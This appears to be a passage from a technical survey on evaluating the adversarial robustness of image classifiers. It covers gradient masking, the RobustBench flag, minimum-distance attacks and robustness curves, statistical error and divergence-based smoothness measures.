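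Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under 10-step PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under Square Attack. The gap is 0.2 points in the regular run above and 16.6 in the unstable one. The next table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten for each setting on CIFAR-100.

| β | Rate 0.01, batch 128 | Rate 0.05, batch 128 | Rate 0.1, batch 128 | Rate 0.1, batch 256 | Rate 0.1, batch 512 |
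|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Small β, small batches and high learning rates all made masking more likely. The number of classes probably matters too. With β = 3 and batches of 256, none of the six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable, but all three runs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, were. Reducing the learning rate during training did not help at β = 1. All three runs were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

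Li and colleagues blame the attack that TRADES uses during training. The attack perturbs an image to move the network's predictions away from those on the clean image, and training reduces the difference. That difference can shrink because the network becomes stable around the image, or because it develops gradients that make the attack fail.

Records from one unstable run fit this explanation. At epoch 102, the FOSC, which estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss, began to climb sharply, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. The gap between accuracy on clean and on perturbed training images suddenly shrank, and in some epochs the network classified the perturbed images better than the clean ones. TRADES already computes predictions on both sets, so this gap can serve as a warning with almost no extra computation. Also at epoch 102, the part of the weight gradient that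 comes from the divergence penalty spiked in several batches, while the cross-entropy part stayed steady.

The most direct evidence comes from replacing the training attack with ordinary PGD, which attacks the true label instead of the clean prediction. With this change, the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy was 4.2 points, close to the 4.3 in regular runs and far below the 14.7 in unstable ones. However, clean accuracy was about three points lower than in regular runs.

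Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In one, the FOSC dropped almost to zero at epoch 142 as clean training accuracy dipped slightly. They attribute this to a difficult batch that caused a large change in the weights and moved the network out of the region where it masked its gradients.

As a remedy, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever the FOSC passes a threshold, and they never select a version of the network saved while the FOSC was high. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method meant to flatten the loss surface, increased the number of unstable runs at β = 3 from seven to all ten.

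Gradient masking can appear and disappear during training, so an evaluator has to compare attacks on the exact version of the network that will be used. Researchers often save the version with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, which favours epochs in which the network masks its gradients.

### The RobustBench flag

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the black-box comparison into AutoAttack. The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and the black-box Square Attack runs last. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (at least 21 images in a test set of 10,000), AutoAttack prints a warning and RobustBench marks the model's result as potentially unreliable.

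The flag came from one case, the k-winners-take-all defence. The original evaluation reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Square Attack, run after the gradient attacks, accounted for more than 10 percentage points of that drop. Running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered accuracy further, to 7.40%.

Counting the images that Square Attack breaks and PGD misses is better than comparing the two attacks' totals. Suppose PGD leaves 50 of 100 images unbroken, Square Attack, run separately, leaves 60, and only 42 survive both. Square Attack has then broken eight images that PGD missed. From the totals alone, PGD would look stronger and there would be no sign of a problem.

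*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares the aggregate results of PGD with those of SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. SPSA was weaker on every model except one with a Laplace kernel, and the paper concludes that only this model masks its gradients. For most models, each SPSA estimate used 16 samples on images of 784 pixels. Such an estimate typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, so SPSA would probably have been weaker than PGD even if some of the other models had masked their gradients moderately.

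Pintor and colleagues make a similar objection to the RobustBench flag. Black-box search is harder and takes more computation than gradient search, so it may also miss the adversarial examples, and then no warning appears. The k-winners-take-all case supports them, since one run of Square Attack missed more than 11 points' worth of adversarial examples that 30 restarts found. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the gradients are sound. Pintor and colleagues prefer to look for faults in the gradient attack itself, which needs no black-box attack. But the flag is worth using too, because a warning is good evidence of a problem and can reveal masking whose cause nobody has thought to check for.

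*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes an automated alternative that flags a model when at least two of three signals appear. One signal is a difference of more than 15 points between white-box and black-box results, a threshold that would miss many of the runs that Li and colleagues' 8-point rule catches. Talluri calls another signal FOSC, but it is actually the average length of the gradient, and long gradients are treated as a sign of masking. This signal would therefore not flag the ballot network with all-zero gradients.

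### Defences re-tested since 2024

RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or optimization loops, because no standard attack is reliable for all of them. The defence "ensemble everything everywhere" shows how far AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a randomized model. The defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise to them, and combines predictions from several layers of one network. Its combining rule, CrossMax, puts the layers' scores on a common scale and takes the third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

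The defense's designers had some evidence against gradient masking. When they started from a blank image and attacked towards "cat" with no limit on the change, the result had visible cat-like features, so the gradients were clearly informative over long distances. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the gradients were much less useful within 8/255. The original attack passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test with planted adversarial examples on only 60% of images, far below the 95% pass mark.

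They then built up a stronger attack in stages. The accuracies below are averages of ten runs on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
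| Best of this and a version of AutoPGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues made the largest single improvement to their CIFAR-10 attack by attacking a copy of the defence that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then testing the resulting images on the real defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, these images should have worked less well than images made for the defence itself. They worked much better, so CrossMax was mainly hiding the direction to adversarial examples.

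AutoAttack can succeed against randomized models. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, a randomized ensemble of diverse networks resisted standard PGD, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to slightly below the average robust accuracy of the individual networks.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation reported near-zero robust accuracy, but its attack was implemented incorrectly. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's image instead of the original. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reran the code and found changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, with a possible maximum of 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and for the corrected version they saved the perturbed images and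 checked them with a separate script.

Fort, who co-designed the defence, reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model under correctly limited attacks. Even 20% is less than half the accuracy measured with AutoAttack for the weaker version. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When a lecture audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong class as the model, but two images are too few to show how often this happens.

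Diffusion purification defences add noise to an image, then use a generative model to remove it before classification, hoping to remove the adversarial change as well. Talluri summarizes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier evaluations had computed the defences' gradients incorrectly and tested too few random draws. When they corrected both problems, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies.

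AutoAttack can give misleading results even on deterministic models. Talluri also describes imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and steers the attack in a poor direction. An attack that treats the terms separately did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### An order for the comparisons

Two attacks provide separate evidence only if they can fail for different reasons. Friedewald and colleagues therefore did not count averaging gradients over random draws as another attack on a deterministic model, where it gives exactly the same result as PGD. The comparisons below start with those that take the least computing time.

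1. On a few hundred images, run FGSM, PGD and a batch of random perturbations at the same radius. If PGD misses an image that either of the others breaks, adjust PGD before going further.
2. Repeat PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. A large difference suggests that the probabilities have saturated.
3. Raise the radius to the full brightness range with both losses. Accuracy should fall to 0%.
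4. Run Square Attack with several restarts on the images that survived PGD, and count how many it breaks.
5. If the model has a random or unusual component, average the gradients over many random draws. Also attack a copy without the component and test the resulting images on the full model.
6. With a separate script, measure every saved change from the original image, and count an image as robust only if it survived every valid attack.

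## Measuring boundary distances and drawing robustness curves

PGD and AutoAttack test one radius at a time. A run at 8/255 can show that an image survives at that radius, but not whether it would fail at 9/255 or survive at 30/255. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the size of that change estimates the image's boundary distance. One run over the test set therefore gives the robust accuracy at every radius.

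### How FAB searches for the boundary

The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, one of the four in AutoAttack, starts from a formula that is exact for linear models. If an image has logit margin m, and g is the gradient of that margin, the ℓp distance to the boundary is

d = |m| / ‖g‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a vertical image, the line classifier's margin is 0.1, and its gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 2 and an ℓ2 norm of 1. The formula gives the distances found earlier, 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm.

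A neural network is not linear, so FAB applies the formula repeatedly. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives these steps.

1. For each wrong class, estimate the distance at which it would overtake the true class, and pick the class with the smallest estimate.
2. Treat the boundary with that class as flat. Find the point on it nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original image, keeping all pixels within the legal brightness range.
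3. Move to a weighted average of these points, with at least 90% of the weight on the one nearest to the current image, and overshoot slightly.
4. If the network misclassifies the new image, record its distance from the original if that is the smallest so far. Then move 10% of the way back towards the original.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, and finish with a short search along the line between the best adversarial example and the original.

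DeepFool, an older attack that uses the same formula, stops at the first misclassified image. Suppose the margin at distance t from an image is 2 − t − t², so the boundary is at t = 1. At the image, the margin is 2 and the slope is −1, so both attacks jump to t = 2 (ignoring the overshoot). DeepFool stops there and reports twice the true distance. FAB moves back to 1.8 and applies the formula again, which gives 1.14. Repeating both steps gives 1.0002.

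When images have many pixels, DeepFool's path can also drift away from the original image, because each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current image. The weighted average in FAB's third step counteracts this drift.

Any such attack returns an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because a closer adversarial example may exist in a direction the attack did not search. A certified radius is a lower bound on that distance.

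### From distances to a robustness curve

An image survives every attack of size ε exactly when the network classifies it correctly and its boundary distance is greater than ε. If dᵢ is the distance for image i, set to zero for images the network already gets wrong, robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of the n test images with dᵢ > ε:

ρ(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[dᵢ > ε],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness curve. It starts at the clean accuracy and drops by 1/n each time ε reaches an image's distance.

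Suppose the attack on the five images in the margin plot used a radius of 8/255, and FAB then finds the following distances.

| Image | Distance (in units of 1/255) | Robust accuracy just beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 (wrong from the start) | 4/5 |
| B | 3 | 3/5 |
| E | 5 | 2/5 |
| C | 9 | 1/5 |
| A | 14 | 0/5 |

The original attack found no adversarial example for E within 8/255, but FAB finds one at 5/255, so robust accuracy at 8/255 falls from 3/5 to 2/5. An attack never returns a distance smaller than the true boundary distance, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every radius.

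*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing results at a single radius with these curves. Researchers were slow to adopt them. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one radius, and five covered a wide range of radii.

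### Reading the shape of the curve

A true robustness curve can't rise as the radius grows. A curve computed from minimum distances can't rise either, even if the attack is weak. A rise can appear only when the evaluator runs a separate fixed-radius attack for each point on the curve, as in the cross-entropy attack on the ballot reader. The rise proves that the attack at the larger radius missed adversarial examples.

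A curve that levels off above zero at large radii also indicates a failed attack. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, about 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network then predicts the same class for all of them, so its accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. If the measured curve stays at 30% beyond that radius, the attack failed to find adversarial examples for many of the images. The evaluator should record these images as surviving at every tested radius. Leaving them out would make the model look less robust than the attack results indicate, and recording their distance as zero, as some code does, has a similar effect.

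A flat stretch at smaller radii can be real, since it only means that few images lie at those distances from the boundary. A sudden change of slope is more suspicious if it occurs at the training radius. Risse and colleagues saw this in networks trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST). Training may have pushed the boundary just past the planned test radius, with little benefit at larger radii.

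When two curves cross, neither model is more robust at every radius. The table gives robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues tested under ℓ∞ attacks. KW trains with a robust loss, and the two MMR methods add a penalty that enlarges boundary distances.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
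| KW | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-Universal | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the five at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. All three radii are common choices for CIFAR-10, so a researcher who reported only one could make either adversarial training or KW look better. Rankings of newer models also depend on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ radius, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

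### How much the distance depends on the attack

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measure how close an attack comes to the smallest known distances. For each image they take the shortest distance that any of the tested attacks found, and draw the curve for these best distances. An attack's optimality score is

(clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve),

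where ε₀ is the radius at which the best curve reaches zero. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best distance on every image.

The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, because each image adds 1/n to the curve's height while ε is below its distance. In the five-image example, the mean is 31/5 = 6.2. Suppose the distances in that example are the best known, and DeepFool returns 6 for B, 10 for E, 14 for C and 14 for A. Its mean is then 8.8. Clean accuracy times ε₀ is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, so DeepFool scores (11.2 − 8.8)/(11.2 − 6.2) = 48%.

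The table shows scores for four attacks on three defended CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ∞ limit. Each attack had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. AutoPGD and FGSM need a fixed radius, so Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved the radius until they had one success and one failure, then bisected between those two radii.

| Attack | Certified defence | Adversarial training variant | k-winners-take-all |
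|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 97.8% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| FAB | 95.4% | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| FGSM | 84.1% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepFool | 79.5% | 27.0% | 0.9% |

FAB is close to the best attack on two networks but almost useless on the k-winners-take-all network, where even single-step FGSM does far better. FAB found an adversarial example for 97.4% of the images on that network, but the examples were much too far from the original images. An evaluator who checked only the success rate would have missed the problem.

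This result limits the claim in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that FAB resists gradient masking. FAB copes with masking caused by very large logits. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy at 8/255 was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy and 0.3% under FAB. But the jumps in the k-winners-take-all network's output probably make FAB's linear estimates wrong at almost every step.

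An attack's score depends on its settings as well as its algorithm. In AttackBench's ImageNet tests under an ℓ∞ limit, AutoPGD scored 39.1% with its original code, which used cross-entropy loss by default, and 97% in a library that used the DLR loss.

No attack scored 100% on average across models, so the safest estimate for each image is the smallest distance found by any of several attacks. Scionis and colleagues automate the choice of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack, or extra steps for an attack, improves the average score most per pass through the network. They tested the resulting sets on 13 defences not used in the selection. Under an ℓ2 limit, a set using 4,000 passes per image did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes.

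### Means, minimums and changes during training

Papers often summarize boundary distances by their mean, which can hide the images that are easiest to attack. Suppose every image is 9/255 from one model's decision boundary, while for another model half the images are at 1/255 and half are at 17/255. Both means are 9/255, but robust accuracy at 8/255 is 100% for the first model and 50% for the second.

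Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by adding up, over all radii, how far each model's curve falls short of the best curve in the group. This removes the need to choose a radius, but a score based on area, like the mean, can hide differences between models at particular radii. It also counts large radii that may be irrelevant to the threat.

The minimum distance has the opposite problem, because it depends on a single image. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, show that the minimum and the mean can move in opposite directions. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The two digits are linearly separable, and for such data gradient descent is known to approach the boundary that maximizes the minimum distance. Only the few images nearest to that boundary determine its position. As training moved the classifier's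 boundary towards that position, the minimum distance rose, but most of the other images ended up closer to the boundary and the mean distance fell. Both trends continued after the classifier stopped making errors on the training images.

Wu and Yu conclude that the mean is the better guide to robustness. It is better than the minimum in their example, but they average absolute distances, so an image far on the wrong side of the boundary raises the mean. Reporting the curve with a low percentile, such as the distance that 90% of images exceed, avoids the problems of both the mean and the minimum.

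Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the mean distance from images to the decision boundary during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. After every pass through the training data, they estimated this distance by running DeepFool on large samples of training and test images, with 1,000 of each in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. The mean distance jumped after the first pass, then declined while test error was still falling. The distance was about the same for training and test images. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary moved even closer to them during training. With adversarial training, the mean distance stayed fairly high.

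If the boundary becomes more curved during training, DeepFool probably overestimates distances more at the end than at the start, so the true decline in distance is steeper than the measured one. The comparison with adversarial training is less reliable. Under an ℓ2 limit, DeepFool scored 67.2% in AttackBench on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 50.0% on an adversarially trained one, so it may overstate the benefit of adversarial training. The difference that Mickisch and colleagues report is consistent with many other results, but its size is uncertain.

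### When the logit margin can replace the distance

Finding an image's boundary distance takes hundreds of passes through the network, while computing its logit margin takes one. Ngnawé and colleagues define the logit margin without using labels, as the gap between the two largest logits. They call a model margin-consistent if ranking images by this margin gives the same order as ranking them by boundary distance.

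For any given radius, a single cut-off on the logit margin separates the vulnerable images from the robust ones in a margin-consistent model. The largest logit margin among the vulnerable images works as the cut-off, since every vulnerable image is at or below it. Every robust image is further from the boundary than all the vulnerable ones, so its logit margin must be above the cut-off.

The reverse also holds, apart from ties. If a model is not margin-consistent, there is a pair of images in which the one closer to the decision boundary has the larger logit margin. At any radius between their two distances, the closer image is vulnerable and the other is not. Any margin cut-off high enough to flag the vulnerable image also flags the robust one, so no cut-off can separate vulnerable from robust images at that radius.

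In real models, boundary distance and logit margin rank images in only partly the same order. Kendall's τ measures their agreement as the share of image pairs that both put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose four images have distances of 2, 4, 6 and 9 (in units of 1/255) and logit margins of 0.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 3.0. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. At a radius of 3/255, a margin cut-off of 1.0 separates the one image whose boundary lies within the radius from the other three. At 5/255, no cut-off can separate the two groups, because the second image is within the radius but has a larger margin than the third, which is outside it.

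Ngnawé and colleagues measured τ for 19 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, using FAB with no limit on the radius. For all but two models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.86. A τ of 0.86 means that the measures rank 93% of pairs in the same order. The exceptions were two CIFAR-10 models, with τ values of 0.28 and 0.43. The logit-margin threshold also flagged more than 80% of the robust images for these two models only.

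The training methods may help explain the exceptions, because both were designed to increase boundary distances directly. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes one of them, DyART, which uses FAB to estimate each image's boundary distance during training and penalizes correctly classified images whose distance is below a target. Such a penalty could change the order of the distances without changing the order of the logit margins to match, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Low robustness does not explain the exceptions, since the model with τ = 0.43 kept 63.89% accuracy under attack, among the highest of the CIFAR-10 models, while a CIFAR-100 model with only 18.95% had a τ of 0.83.

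Since τ depends on estimated distances, Ngnawé and colleagues checked FAB against AutoAttack. For each model, they compared the share of correctly classified images with a FAB distance above 8/255 to AutoAttack's robust accuracy at that radius. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This supports FAB's estimates near 8/255, but the comparison doesn't test whether FAB correctly orders images much closer to the boundary or further from it. AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so the check is not fully independent.

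A Lipschitz bound does not guarantee that a model is margin-consistent, because it sets a maximum margin at each distance from the decision boundary but no minimum. With L = 10, an image at distance 0.1 can have any margin up to 1, and an image at distance 0.5 can have any margin up to 5. If their margins are 0.9 and 0.3, both limits hold, but the image closer to the boundary has the larger margin.

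Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a stronger condition, that the network's internal features preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. In their measurements, boundary distances correlated with distances between features, which correlated with logit margins. These correlations fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

For the two inconsistent models, a small network was trained to predict the distance from the features, using 5,000 training images with known FAB distances. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other, both still below every other model. An evaluator should measure τ on test images, since a related correlation between features and logits in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* was 0.88 on training data but 0.64 on validation data.

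### Sampling error and training seeds

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different robust accuracy. If the measured share is p on n images, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a robust accuracy of 48%, this gives the following intervals.

| Test images | Margin of error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 38% to 58% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 45% to 51% |
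| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 47% to 49% |

Pintor and colleagues used 100 images for each defence, which is enough to show a fall from 95% to 1% but not to rank two defences at 48% and 53%.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 images survives the attack, it gives an error of zero, even though a model with a true survival rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in 20. The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. If the attack is too weak, it overestimates robustness, and a larger test set narrows the interval without correcting the overestimate.

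A band for the whole curve must be wider, because chance could produce a large error at any of many radii. A band of ±1.36/√n around the measured curve contains the entire true curve with at least 95% probability. With 1,000 images, that is ±4.3 percentage points, so if two measured curves cross but stay within a point or two of each other, the crossing may be due to chance.

Comparing two models on the same images gives a more precise result than comparing two separate percentages. Suppose model A keeps 48% of 1,000 images and model B keeps 51%. Treating the results as independent gives a difference of 3 points with an error of ±4.4, which could easily be chance. But if 440 images survive on both models, 40 only on A and 70 only on B, the evidence comes from the 110 images on which the models differ. With b and c as the counts of images that survive on only one model, the error is

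±1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or ±2.0 points here, and the interval of about 1 to 5 points excludes zero. If the models differed on 510 images instead, 240 to 270, the error would be ±4.4 points again. The evaluator therefore has to save the result for each image as well as the totals.

A paired test can show that one trained network is more robust than another, but not that one training method is better, because retraining the same network with a different random seed changes the result. The change is sometimes drastic, as in the unstable TRADES runs.

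An evaluator comparing methods should train several networks with each method and treat every network as one observation. Suppose three runs of one method give 47.6%, 48.1% and 48.3%, and three runs of another give 47.9%, 48.7% and 48.9%. The means differ by 0.5 points, but with so few runs the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.5 to +1.5 points. Testing each network on more images would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the remaining variation comes from training.

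### Curves for more than one norm

We can infer little about robustness in one norm from a curve for another. If a CIFAR-10 image's ℓ∞ distance is exactly 8/255, its ℓ2 distance could be anywhere from 0.03, if changing one value is enough, to 1.74, if every value has to change. The usual ℓ2 test radius falls inside that range, so the ℓ∞ distance does not determine whether a perturbation within that radius could change the prediction.

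Even for linear classifiers, the ranking can change with the norm. If we ignore the brightness limits, each distance is the margin divided by a norm of the gradient, and a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. Switching norms therefore multiplies all of a model's distances by the same factor. This factor can differ between models, so two curves that cross in one norm may not cross in the other.

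Risse and colleagues found similar reversals in neural networks. They compared MMR-Universal, which aims at robustness in all ℓp norms, with a network trained with MMR and adversarial training against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1. The ℓ2-trained network was more robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but MMR-Universal was more robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. A third network, trained with MMR and adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes, had better robustness curves than MMR-Universal in both norms, so a method's stated aim doesn't reliably predict the robustness it achieves.

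Scionis and colleagues draw curves for four norms: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ0 (the number of changed values). The ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms measure attacks that concentrate on a few pixels, which RobustBench's rankings don't cover. Each norm needs its own attacks. In AttackBench, for example, σ-zero was the best attack for ℓ0 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while versions of AutoPGD led for ℓ∞.

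Results for several norms can be combined by taking the average, the worst single result, or the share of images that survive every attack. Suppose 50 of 100 images survive an ℓ∞ attack, 60 survive an ℓ2 attack and 30 survive an ℓ1 attack. The average is 47% and the worst single result is 30%, but the share that survives all three attacks could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. This share measures robustness to an attacker who can choose the norm separately for each image, and calculating it requires the results for individual images.

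Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models are attacked under several norms. That figure depends heavily on the radius chosen for each norm, since a large ℓ1 radius could make almost any model look weak. Talluri also summarizes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average had improved.

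Rotations, blurring and similar changes have no natural norm, but an evaluator can still plot accuracy against their strength, such as the largest permitted angle. At a limit of 30 degrees, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle up to 30. Testing only at 30 degrees would miss failures at smaller angles, such as 12 degrees, and the resulting curve could rise as the limit increases.

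## Measuring how far predictions move: divergence-based smoothness

Robust accuracy and boundary distance depend only on whether the predicted class changes. An attack can shift the probabilities a long way without changing the class, and a model whose probabilities shift that far within the radius isn't locally smooth there. A divergence measures this shift as one number per image and doesn't need the true label. It is easy to misread because a large value doesn't mean the class changed, and even a fairly small shift can change it.

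### KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Let p be the model's class probabilities on the clean image and q its probabilities on the perturbed one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where the sum runs over all classes. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping p and q usually gives a different value, and KL(p‖q) has no upper limit, since qᵢ can be arbitrarily small for a class to which the clean prediction gives weight.

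The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both predictions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The table shows two images of the first class. The attack changes the predicted class of one and not of the other.

| | Class changes | Class holds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities, p | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
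| Perturbed probabilities, q | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| JS(p, q) | 0.05 | 0.13 |

By all three measures, the prediction that kept its label moved further than the one whose label changed. It started with far more confidence, so its top class could lose 0.38 of its probability and still rank first. Ranking the two images by divergence would therefore wrongly list the one that kept its label as more vulnerable.

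### Taking the measurement

1. Choose the divergence and, for KL, the order of its arguments. KL(p‖q), with the clean prediction first, is the more common choice.
2. Fix the norm and the radius, and decide whether to look for the worst perturbation or to average over random or natural ones.
3. For the worst case, run PGD with the divergence as its loss, starting from several random points. For the average, draw many perturbations per image and take the mean.
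4. Save the divergence and the predicted class for every image.
5. Report the median and a high percentile over the test set, separately for images the model classifies correctly and incorrectly.

The random start in step 3 is essential. At the clean image the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. Without the random start, PGD would never move, and the evaluator would record perfect smoothness for any model.

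The mean divergence over the test set can hide a few images with very large divergences. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) instead defines robustness by the proportion of images for which some perturbation within the radius pushes the divergence above a chosen threshold. If the divergence is 1 when the predicted class changes and 0 when it doesn't, this is the proportion of images whose predicted class an attacker can change.

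### How much movement a flip needs

A class change, or flip, does require some minimum divergence. Let g be the gap between the two largest clean probabilities, and suppose a perturbation lets class j catch up with the leading class a. Then qⱼ ≥ qₐ, while pₐ − pⱼ is at least g, so

(pₐ − qₐ) + (qⱼ − pⱼ) ≥ pₐ − pⱼ ≥ g.

The two brackets are changes in two different probabilities, so the summed absolute change over all classes, ‖p − q‖₁, is at least g. Pinsker's inequality states that ‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q)). Combining the two gives

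KL(p‖q) ≥ g²/2.

For the image whose class changed, g is 0.50 and the divergence of 0.19 nats exceeds the threshold of 0.125. For the other image, g is 0.97 and the threshold is 0.47, so a perturbation with a divergence of 0.42 cannot change the class. The exact minimums are somewhat higher than these thresholds from Pinsker's inequality, at 0.147 nats for the first image and 0.63 for the second. Setting the top two probabilities to their average and leaving the rest unchanged produces a tie with this minimum divergence.

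To certify an image as safe, the largest divergence anywhere within the radius must be below g²/2. An attack can't establish this because it gives only a lower bound on that maximum. If the largest divergence PGD finds is 0.42 nats, another permitted perturbation may still reach 0.9. Random sampling has the same problem. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, trains networks to keep the divergence small under noise and blur, and cautions that small values on sampled perturbations do not bound the worst case. A certificate needs a proven upper bound on how fast the output can change.

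### From virtual adversarial training to TRADES

The worst-case divergence began as a training target. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, define a model's local distributional smoothness at an image as minus the largest KL divergence that any perturbation within the radius can cause. Virtual adversarial training rewards high smoothness. It compares the perturbed prediction with the network's own clean prediction instead of a label, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) notes that the definition would work with any divergence, not only KL.

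The gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image, so the method finds its perturbation by power iteration. It takes a tiny step in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient's direction for the next tiny step. Repeating this turns the direction towards the one in which the divergence curves upward most steeply, and the final perturbation is a step of length ε in the resulting direction. A later paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), reports that no more than two forward and backward passes are enough to approximate the training gradient. Power iteration therefore also takes little compute as a diagnostic, but it chooses its direction from the model's behaviour very close to the image, so PGD over the whole radius may find a larger divergence.

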